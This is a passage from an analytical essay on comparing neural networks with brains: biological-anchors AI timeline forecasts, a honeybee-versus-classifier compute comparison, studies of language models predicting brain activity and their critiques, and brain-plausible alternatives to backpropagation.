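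The computer would also have to work out when each nerve cell fires. Carlsmith allowed 10<sup>2</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> FLOP a second per cell, which for 100 billion cells again comes to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that synapses outnumber cells by about a thousand to one, so the cells account for most of the computation only if imitating a cell takes over a thousand times as much as imitating a synapse. She expected critics to say that the brain must do more computing somewhere that nobody has noticed. The dendrites are an obvious candidate, given how large a network it took to imitate a single neuron. Carlsmith had looked into many such possibilities and found most of them implausible.

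*Estimating Brain Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition* quotes an older calculation that starts from the eye. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec multiplied a million optic nerve fibres by 1,000 layers of simple processing and by ten images a second, and got 10 billion simple operations a second for human vision. By 1988 he had an estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> for the whole brain, and expected human-level AI by about 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Human-level AI did not arrive by then, although supercomputers reached that speed roughly on schedule.

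### From a brain to a date

Cotra thought that forecasts like Moravec's had left out the compute needed to find the right program. A computer as powerful as a brain is no use without that program, and finding it by training takes far more compute than running it.

Cotra first raised the brain estimate tenfold, to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP a second. She multiplied it by about 100 because, she argued, engineered products tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, as cameras are compared with eyes, and this was her estimate of the gap for the networks of 2020. She then divided by ten because a useful model need not do everything a brain does. With the designs of the time, a network using that much computation would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. She estimated that training it would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP, depending mainly on the delay between the model's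 actions and feedback on whether they had worked.

She also tried some quite different ways of estimating the training. A childhood of about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the other extreme, all the animals that ever lived add up to

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{20}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{5}\ \text{FLOP a second} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP},$$

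with every animal treated as a nematode worm, because nematodes are so numerous that the others hardly affect the total. A further estimate treated the roughly 750 megabytes of the human genome as the number of parameters to be found. Cotra weighted these "biological anchors" by how plausible she found them, giving only 5 per cent to the childhood figure, and asked when somebody would be able to afford the training.

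*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that the answer was a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### Bees in a maze

In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy who posts as guicost, tested the bee comparison in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the task. A desktop computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a person takes a second or two, during which the brain performs a few quadrillion operations by Carlsmith's central estimate. This does not make a desktop a quadrillion times better designed than a brain, because brains did not evolve to do sums.

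Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which the learner sorts pictures after seeing only a few examples of each kind. It is a rough test of the ability to learn something new, and researchers had tried it on both bees and networks.

Honeybees can learn to pick out symmetrical patterns with about 85 per cent accuracy, and to tell Monets from Picassos. In a 2005 experiment by Adrian Dyer and colleagues, bees learned to prefer a photograph of one person's face to a stylised drawing of a face, and could then tell that person's photograph from other people's. They needed about 30 rounds of practice to do this reasonably well. The test used only one photograph of each person, so the bees may simply have memorised it.

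Shor's comparison uses a harder experiment, which Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. They built a maze with three chambers:

1. In the first chamber, the bee saw a sample picture on the far wall and flew through a hole in that wall.
2. From the second, it could see four pictures through a transparent partition, each with a tube beside it.
3. In the third, it landed on one of the tubes. Only the tube by the matching picture led to sugar water, and the first landing counted as the bee's answer.

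The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Training took three days, and each bee collected about 80 rewards. Zhang and colleagues kept moving the correct picture to stop them learning its position, and checked that the bees weren't finding the sugar by smell.

During training, the correct choice was always an exact copy of the sample. The bees chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, and did as well at matching exact copies of new pictures. In the classification test, the four choices were new pictures and none was a copy of the sample, so a bee that had seen one landscape had to pick out a different landscape. The bees still scored about 60 per cent. They still earned sugar for right answers during this test, so they may have learned a little as they went, although the researchers kept the sessions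 short to limit this.

The bees evidently did no worse when they had to match by category, so something else must have limited them to 60 per cent. Shor blames their eyesight. A bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 × 100 pixels, and from the second chamber each picture would have filled only about 20 × 20 of them. The bees may also have recognised the right picture more often than they flew to it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on the post that a bee might classify correctly 90 per cent of the time but sometimes want to do something else.

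### Counting the operations

Shor chose a network that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues described in 2019. It receives one labelled example from each of five categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, and then assigns a new picture to one of them. The pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, not much sharper than what the bees saw. The network got 72.8 per cent right. Shor calculated that the bees' 60 per cent with four choices was equivalent to about 55 per cent with five, so the network was more accurate. Other networks scored up to about 90 per cent, but Shor wanted the one closest to the bees.

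Shor did not count the network's operations directly. Instead, the estimate started from ResNet-18, a well-known network with 18 layers that needs about 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP for a 112 × 112 picture, and scaled it down to 12 layers and a smaller picture:

$$5\times10^{8}\times\frac{12}{18}\times\left(\frac{32}{112}\right)^2 \approx 2.7\times10^{7}$$

(Shor's published result is 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>, because the post has 122 where it should have 112. The slip makes no difference at this level of precision.)

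The bee's figure depends on seven numbers.

| Quantity | Shor's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>9</sup> | A 2001 review of bee brains |
| Firings per synapse per second | 0.3 | Human range of 0.1 to 1 |
| FLOP per firing | 10 | Human range of 1 to 100 |
| Nerve cells | 10<sup>6</sup> | The same review |
| FLOP a second per cell, to decide when it fires | 10<sup>4</sup> | Human range of 10<sup>2</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> |
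| Share of the brain at work on the task | One third | Size of the mushroom bodies, a centre for learning |
| Seconds per picture | 5 | A guess, since a whole visit took up to 30 |

Together they give

$$\left(10^{9}\times 0.3\times 10 + 10^{6}\times 10^{4}\right)\times\frac{1}{3}\times 5 \approx 2\times10^{10}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

On these figures, the bee used about a thousand times as much compute as the network to classify one picture, and was less accurate.

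The bee's total ranges from 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, depending on whether the three quantities borrowed from human brains are set to their lowest or highest values. More than three quarters of the central estimate for the whole brain comes from computing when cells fire, which is also the least certain number in the table. The synapse count matters much less. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, infer from the wiring of the fruit fly that a bee has fewer than half a billion synapses, but halving Shor's figure would lower the total by little more than a tenth.

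The network's figure appears to be about 50 times too low. ResNet-18 shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width before most of its layers process it. The network that Lee and colleagues used keeps the picture at full size through its first three layers and increases the number of filters from 64 to 640 by the end. Counting its multiplications and additions directly gives about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture. Shor said that a direct count would probably be more accurate but did not know how to make one. With this correction, the bee uses about 20 times as much compute as the network, rather than a thousand times as much.

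### A specialist and a whole animal

The network that Lee and colleagues built does only this kind of test, while a bee's brain has many other tasks. Shor says this difference is probably the largest source of bias in the comparison. Marshall and Barron, who want robotics to borrow more from insects (Marshall also works for Opteran, a robotics company), point out that a bee uses under a million nerve cells to find its way over several kilometres, judge which flowers are worth visiting, tell its hive mates where to find them and help raise the next generation. An animal that only had to sort pictures could presumably manage with a much smaller brain.

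Shah guessed that allowing for all this would change the result by a factor of about 50. There are rough estimates of the effect of other objections too, though some of these objections overlap.

| Objection | Whom it helps | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| The network does a broader job badly or not at all | Bee | 50-fold (Shah's guess) |
| Only part of the mushroom bodies works on the task | Bee | 10- to 300-fold, if the share is like Carlsmith's guess for people's visual cortex |
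| The network's compute is too low | Bee | 50-fold |
| The bee's count leaves out its optic lobes, which process what it sees | Network | Up to 3-fold |
| Engineers could slim the network down with little loss of accuracy | Network | 10-fold or more, according to a commenter |

Shah's correction and the direct count would each reduce the thousandfold gap to about twentyfold. If both are right, the bee comes out slightly ahead. So the evidence is compatible with Cotra's original impression that the bee and the classifier are about equally efficient, but also with either being a hundred times more efficient than the other.

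None of these figures includes the compute used for learning. One commenter pointed out that networks use most of their compute in training, while Shor compared only what it takes to classify one picture afterwards. Bees also need far less data. They learned the matching game from about 80 rewarded visits and then extended it to categories without being trained to, while such networks practise on orders of magnitude more example tasks. But bees don't start from random parameters. Marshall and Barron say that bees can fly without practice and need only about twenty minutes of flights around the hive to find their way in the area, and they credit this to "pre-training" by evolution. Shor also thought that the bees' advantage might come from what they already knew.

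Shor also put the result into Cotra's forecasting model. If networks need a thousand times less compute than brains, a model as capable as a person should need only about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP a second to run, which is 10,000 times less than Cotra assumed. The compute needed for training falls even further, because a smaller model also needs less training data. The forecast's median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised readers to move only to about 2045, since the comparison was so uncertain. Shah's corrected version, in which a model needs 20 times less compute than a brain, also led him to about 2045.

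### Where the inference breaks

Written out as an argument from analogy, Cotra's inference has these premises:

1. The network does about as much calculation as the brain.
2. That amount of calculation is what gives the brain its ability.
3. The network lacks nothing else that the ability needs.

As far as anyone can tell, the first is roughly true of the bee and the classifier, but only because the uncertainty is so large.

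The second is false as it stands. A network with random parameters does the same amount of calculation per picture as it does after training, but it can't classify anything. Compute therefore limits a network's abilities without determining them. Comparing a language model's training with a person's childhood gives another example. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is 36 times Cotra's figure for a childhood, and the model still needed tens of thousands of times more text than a person encounters.

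Marshall and Barron instead attribute the bee's efficiency to the structure of its brain. Parts of the brain have a layout that suits one particular job, such as working out direction from polarised light in the sky. Their argument is persuasive about navigation, but they don't measure how much compute this structure saves.

Classifying pictures doesn't require assuming the third premise, because the network's score shows that it has what the task needs. The premise fails for everything else a bee does, because the classifier has no goals, no memory of places and no way to move. Its success on one visual task therefore doesn't show that networks with a bee's compute have a bee's abilities. A human brain does about 100,000 times as much calculation as Shor's estimate for a bee's, so a match at the bee's level is weak evidence about networks with a human brain's compute.

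Cotra did not claim that compute was enough by itself. She also included what it would take to find the right program, and expected better methods to reduce this over time. Her forecast therefore relies on a weaker version of the second premise: once developers can train a network of about a brain's size, their methods will be good enough to give it comparable abilities. A commenter on Shor's post objected that this is still a big assumption, since nobody can say when the right algorithm will be found.

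### Equal compute, different methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the compute needed for human-level AI depends on how much the builders know, so it is not a fixed number that can be inferred from a brain. They could need less than a brain uses if they understood intelligence well, or might need vastly more if they understood it badly. Knowing how fast computers improve is therefore no help without also knowing how fast understanding improves and how much compute each level of understanding requires.

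He gave reasons to expect a large difference between brains and chips in particular. A typical nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognises at a glance must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates for this by doing an immense number of things at once. A fast chip can take a thousand steps that a brain would do at the same time and do them one after another, but a thousand slow units can't speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. A job that takes a brain a huge number of operations may therefore take a chip very few.

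Alexander illustrated a similar worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist reasons that the moon already does, so a ship will too once shipyards can build one as big as the moon. Such a ship would match the moon in size, but size is not what keeps the moon in space.

That comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because compute is related to ability. For a given design and enough data, larger networks trained with more compute reliably make smaller errors. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. If an expensive, unimaginative way of building such a model will be affordable by a certain date, then cleverer ways should succeed sooner. But this argument works only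 if the expensive way would succeed, which is what the brain analogy was supposed to show.

Cotra also acknowledged to Filan that her model's estimate of the training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

By 2022 Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible and that the dates under serious discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

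Cotra's main error was underestimating the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it; the brain estimate mattered less. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is the difference between a 600-fold increase and a 140,000-fold one. Most of the error came from better training methods, which cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, while Cotra had allowed for a factor of about 1.3.

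Cotra had based that number mainly on a study of how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. The requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months, and she assumed that progress toward a harder goal would be slower. Progress was actually faster on the hard problems, where there was more left to improve. An analyst named John Crox put the real growth rates into a later version of the model, which gave a date of 2030.

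Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra was right about steady, measurable progress, and that Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but that the new kind of method he expected has not appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same month, counts models that reason at length before answering as such a method. It also objects to averaging the anchors, since an average is only as good as the estimates in it and the number of nematodes has no bearing on how people evolved. One reader answered that reasoning at length soon becomes too expensive to change the long-run trend much.

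The corrected date is weak evidence of whether the analogy with brains was sound. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the training compute required would shift the date by less than three years. An estimate unrelated to brains could have given nearly the same forecast if it was within a few orders of magnitude of Cotra's. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the scaling laws of neural networks, rather than any comparison with brains, to set a limit on the compute that a transformative model would need.

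## Networks that predict brain activity

The honeybee comparison compared only how much a brain and a network calculate. Neuroscientists can make a closer comparison by checking whether activity inside a network predicts activity in a brain given the same pictures or sentences. Some networks predict brain activity so well that researchers have treated them as models of how people see or understand language.

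### From unit outputs to a score

A typical study goes like this:

1. Monkeys look at pictures, or people read sentences, while researchers record their brain activity. Electrodes pick up single nerve cells or small groups of them. Functional MRI (fMRI) follows blood flow in small cubes of brain called voxels, each containing a few hundred thousand nerve cells.
2. The researchers give the same items to a network and record the output of every unit in one layer.
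3. Using about 80 per cent of the items, they find the weighted sum of the unit outputs that best fits each voxel or cell.
4. They fix the weights, predict the responses to the remaining items and correlate the predictions with the real recordings.
5. They divide the correlation by a ceiling, because even a perfect model could not predict noise.

In symbols,

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{r}{c}$$

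where x<sub>i</sub> are the unit outputs, w<sub>i</sub> the weights, ŷ the predicted response, r the correlation and c the ceiling. If two units put out 2 and 1 for a sentence, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.3, the predicted response is 0.7.

The ceiling is the highest correlation that the recordings are thought to allow. It is below 1 because a person who reads the same sentence twice produces two different scans. Researchers estimate it from how well recordings agree with each other. A network's score is its correlation divided by the ceiling, so with a ceiling of 0.32, a correlation of 0.24 scores 75 per cent. Even a network that scores 100 per cent can predict the recordings poorly, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of their variation (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

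The weighted sum also raises the network's score, because it includes only the units that help with prediction. A high score means that someone could predict the brain's responses from the network's, but the two could still work quite differently.

### Monkeys looking at pictures

The method's first big success was in vision. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 168 sites in macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 pictures of animals, boats, chairs and other objects on unrelated backgrounds.

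Yamins and colleagues tested thousands of small networks on the same pictures. The better a network was at sorting the objects, the better it tended to predict the responses of the monkeys' cells. The correlation was 0.78 among networks they selected, without using brain data, for sorting objects well. Their best network predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation, about twice as much as any earlier model. Predictions based only on each picture's category were less accurate, so the network had captured more than the categories.

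Later networks predict brain activity better. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* gives a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88 for IT, or roughly 77 per cent of the explainable variation. Early layers best predicted V4, an earlier area of the pathway, and later layers best predicted IT, so the order of the layers roughly matched the order of processing in the brain.

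In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues launched Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict a range of brain recordings and behaviour. By then, among networks that got more than about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs right, the more accurate ones were no longer reliably better at predicting brain activity.

### People reading sentences

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of recordings from the brain's language areas. The best model, GPT2-XL (OpenAI, 2019, 1.5 billion parameters), scored close to 100 per cent of the ceiling on two sets and 32 per cent on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better (r = 0.44). Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is built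 around prediction.

One objection was that these models had been trained on far more text than any person encounters. To address this, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, trained smaller GPT-2 models on between 1 million and 1 billion words. The model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters in ten years, predicted brain responses as well as a fully trained model. The one trained on 10 million words did significantly worse.

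But a child-sized amount of text was enough only with repetition. The 100-million-word model read its corpus more than a dozen times, processing 1.87 billion tokens in total, so like many BabyLM entries it processed more text than a child encounters. In a second experiment, Hosseini and colleagues tested a model at several points as it read a much larger corpus for the first time. After 105 million tokens, it still matched brain activity significantly less well than the fully trained model. It had caught up by the next test, at about 1 billion tokens.

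### Sentences from the same passage

Both language studies also have a more basic problem. In the main set of recordings, people read passages of three or four sentences, such as a description of a clarinet. Schrimpf and colleagues divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so the weights tested on a sentence had usually been fitted to others from the same passage. Brain recordings change slowly, and neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings partly for reasons unrelated to language.

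Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how much this matters by building a predictor that represented only which sentences were close together in time and contained no language. With the random division, it outperformed GPT2-XL and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of what GPT2-XL predicted in the two experiments behind these recordings.

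They then kept whole passages out of the fitting, which makes the dummy predictor useless. GPT2-XL still predicted 3.4 per cent of the variation in the recordings on average, but much simpler features together predicted 3.2 per cent. These were the length of each sentence, its position in the passage, and static word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers whatever its context. Combining GPT2-XL with all the simpler features gave 3.8 per cent.

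*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models. The table shows its results beside the original scores.

| Recordings | Ceiling | GPT2-XL's original score, % of ceiling | Share of GPT2-XL's predictions that simple features explain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100 | Over 85 |
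| Electrodes, single sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100 | Over 80 |
| fMRI, spoken stories | 0.20 | 32 | Nearly 100 |

The simple features were word position and word rate, plus static embeddings for the short passages. Among models that take context into account, the link between how well a model predicted words and how well it predicted brain activity was no longer significant. Hadidi and colleagues also list the study by Hosseini and colleagues among those that split sentences at random between training and test sets, so its result for models trained on a child-sized amount of text needs repeating with whole passages held out.

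Static embeddings contain the meanings of words, so the part of the match with brain activity that they account for still concerns language. But a list of word meanings can't follow an argument or answer a question, so this part of the match is little evidence of whether a model can.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, in *Open reviews* (2025), accepted the correction but warned against dismissing the whole field. He pointed out that the recordings were unusual and came from few people. Caucheteux and King had found the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity in much larger samples, with 100 people in fMRI scanners and 95 in another kind of scanner. Hadidi and colleagues agree that the problem is not widespread. Only one of the 28 studies they checked that used other recordings had divided its data at random.

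*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match between language models and brain activity remains when researchers reduce the number of features, and that it appears only in models trained on human language. These findings are good reasons to think some of the match is real, though they don't show what causes it.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set much stricter conditions, and none of 146 comparisons met them. Among other things, a model had to beat scrambled versions of its own features and reproduce the pattern of agreement between brains. The pattern test was also run with brain activity in place of the model. In one set of recordings, a brain's activity from one session passed. In another set, one person's brain activity failed when it was substituted for another's, so a language model's failure on that test in that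 set means little.

Even a real match between a language model and brain activity need not come from prediction. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, suggest instead that learning to predict words leads a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including describing brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a match in Mandarin, English and French speakers, but the predictability of the words did not explain which model layers matched best.

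### Bigger and better models

If language models were capable because they resemble the brain, they should keep getting better at predicting brain activity as they become more capable. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) notes that several studies have found larger models to predict it better. Recent results suggest that this improvement soon stops, or that part of it comes from the method of comparison.

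*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) followed a family of language models through training. The models' match with the brain correlated strongly with their scores on language tasks (0.73 to 0.95). However, the match levelled off after about 10 per cent of the training text, while the scores rose later. In *From Language to Cognition*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because the match follows a model's grasp of the rules and patterns of language, which the model acquires early, while its reasoning and knowledge of the world keep improving.

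Increasing model size beyond a certain point also seems to do little to improve predictions of brain activity. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Models with 13 or 14 billion parameters were not systematically better at predicting the recordings than models with about 7 billion.

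A larger model also has an unfair advantage because the weighted sum can draw on more units. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size. With this correction, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed.

Researchers outside the companies that build the leading models of 2026 can't easily extend these results to those models, because the method requires access to the network's internal activity. But if the pattern holds, models have gained most of their present abilities without becoming any more like the brain's language areas.

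### Predicting for the wrong reason

In 2023, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the broader criticism, mainly about vision, that a network can predict brain activity accurately even when it relies on different features from the brain. This can happen because many features occur together in ordinary photographs. Things with feathers are usually shaped like birds, so a network that relies on feathers could predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape.

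Bowers and colleagues recommended controlled experiments, in which researchers change one feature and keep the others the same. One such experiment uses pictures with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant. They reviewed many findings from experiments of this kind in psychology, on how people group the parts of a scene, perceive the relations between parts and see partly hidden objects as whole. They concluded that networks at the top of the Brain-Score ranking reproduced very few of these findings.

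A problem with the weighted sum supports part of their case. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. The researchers then generated artificial judgements from each model in turn and tested whether the method could identify the model that had produced them. The best-fitting model was not always the right one. Because the method can pick the wrong model even when the right one is among the candidates, a narrow lead in a ranking is weak evidence that one model resembles the brain more than another.

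In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, including Bowers, raise a similar objection about behaviour. An earlier study had found that people take longer to solve problems on which a model writes more reasoning. But a hard problem could slow down two quite different processes, so this correlation doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way.

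Researchers who use these networks gave two main replies to Bowers and colleagues. James DiCarlo and others objected that the critics had no better model, and proposed adding psychological experiments to Brain-Score. Tal Golan and others argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain. On that view, if one network fails, that is evidence against that network, and a different design or different training may succeed. This seems right. For example, networks trained on repainted photographs learned to prefer shape. But it also means that one network's success is weak evidence for the others.

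The most convincing defence comes from experiments that use networks to change brain activity. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design unnatural images that should make chosen cells in a monkey's V4 fire as strongly as possible. Many of the cells responded more strongly than they had to any of the natural photographs. Greta Tuckute and colleagues later used GPT2-XL to find sentences that raised or lowered activity in people's language areas. Because these images and sentences were unusual and chosen to produce a particular effect, the results are harder to explain by features that merely happen to occur together in ordinary photographs or text. They still don't show that the network and the brain arrive at their responses in the same way.

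### How a brain could learn without backpropagation

A trained network and a brain could have similar activity even if they learned in different ways. Backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all modern networks, "wasn't directly based in neuroscience" (*AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). It is also hard to see how a brain could carry it out.

A network with two connections in a row is enough to show the difficulty. The first multiplies the input x by w₁ to give h, and the second multiplies h by w₂ to give the output. If e is the output minus the right answer, the slopes of half the squared error are

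$$\text{for } w_2:\; e\,h \qquad\qquad \text{for } w_1:\; e\,w_2\,x$$

The change to the first connection depends on the strength of the second, w₂. A computer can look up w₂, but in a brain it would be the strength of a synapse between a different pair of cells, and no known mechanism makes that strength available at the first synapse. The error would also have to travel backwards, although synapses mainly pass signals one way. The cortex does have many connections running back from later areas to earlier ones, but these change the earlier cells' activity, whereas the errors in backpropagation do not change the network's activity.

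Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues partly got around the first difficulty in 2016 by sending the error back through fixed random connections instead of exact copies of the forward ones. If x is 1, w₂ is 3 and e is 1, the correct slope for w₁ is 3. A random return connection of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.5, which is too small but has the right sign. With a return connection of −0.5, w₁ would at first change in the wrong direction, but during training the forward connections tend to align with the random ones. The method worked on small tasks, but it did far worse than backpropagation when a group including Lillicrap tried it on ImageNet in 2018.

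In a 2020 review, Lillicrap and colleagues suggested that the brain might approximate backpropagation using differences in neural activity. Feedback from later areas would shift the activity of earlier cells towards a pattern that would have given a better result. Each synapse could then adjust its strength according to how the feedback changed activity in the cells it connects, without information from elsewhere.

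Predictive coding is an older proposal. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* describes Rao and Ballard's model of vision, in which each level of the brain sends a prediction of activity to the level below, which sends back only the errors. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that a network of this kind can learn in nearly the same way as one trained by backpropagation, with each connection using only local information.

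Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 that such networks can also learn better in some circumstances. They imagine a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell fish. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but still smells the fish. Afterwards, it should expect less sound but just as much smell.

Suppose that sight activates one inner unit, which produces expectations of a sound and a smell, and that all three connections have a strength of 1. If the sound is absent, backpropagation weakens the connection from sight to the inner unit and the one from the inner unit to the expected sound. If both connections fall to 0.9, the expected sound drops to 0.81, but the expected smell also drops, to 0.9.

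In the alternative method, the inner unit's activity h first settles on a compromise between what sight suggests (1), the missing sound (0) and the smell (1). It takes the value that minimises

$$(h-1)^2 + (0-h)^2 + (1-h)^2,$$

which is 2/3. Only then do the connections change, each moving towards what would have produced the settled activity. With the step size set so that the connection from sight again falls to 0.9, the connection to smell *rises* to 1.07 and makes up for most of the loss.

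| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 |
| What happened | 0 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After settling first | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The method reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. In simulations by Song and colleagues, it did better than backpropagation when examples were few, arrived one at a time or came from changing tasks. It also reproduced some results from experiments on people and animals. But the networks were small, and nobody has trained a leading language model this way. On ordinary chips, the settling takes many extra steps for each example.

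### Why an unlike rule need not be better

The difficulty of fitting backpropagation into a brain is poor evidence for Byrnes's view that people are data-efficient because the brain learns differently from neural networks. Each synapse in a brain can use only local information, a restriction that computers don't have. If the brain's learning rule approximates backpropagation, as Lillicrap and colleagues suggest, each change it makes is likely to be somewhat less accurate than one made by exact backpropagation.

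The learning rule is also only one influence on data efficiency. DQN and EfficientZero V2 both learned by backpropagation, yet DQN needed hundreds of times as much play to learn each Atari game. The difference came from what the programs predicted and how they reused their experience. A better rule might still explain part of the human advantage, and Song and colleagues' results make that worth testing on large networks.

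A network can be capable without resembling a brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers, the design behind current language models, are surprisingly powerful but very unlike brains. They have no internal activity that continues by itself and no sense of time.

### From a match to an ability

Inferring that a network has an ability because it predicts brain activity well requires the same three premises as any other argument from likeness to a brain. A high prediction score supports the first premise, that the network resembles the brain in some respect. This evidence is fairly strong for networks that recognise objects and weaker for language models, at least where sentence position and the meanings of individual words predict brain activity almost as well.

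The second premise, that the shared activity gives the brain the ability, depends on which part of the brain the researchers recorded. The language areas are necessary for language but apparently not for much of thinking, since people with severe damage to them can lose nearly all their language and still do arithmetic or play chess. Even a perfect match with these areas would therefore be no evidence that a model can reason. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two abilities in language models as well, and treats the match with the language areas as a sign of some correspondence in how models and people represent language.

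GPT2-XL is a good counterexample to the third premise, that the network lacks nothing else it needs. It scored close to 100 per cent on two of the three sets of brain recordings, but it lacked a person's command of language. It often failed to keep a story coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and it also could not reliably add two large numbers.

A network's score for predicting brain activity is measured after training, so it can't show how efficiently the network learned. The vision networks that best predict the activity of a monkey's brain cells have usually been trained on more than a million labelled photographs, whereas monkeys learn to see without such training.
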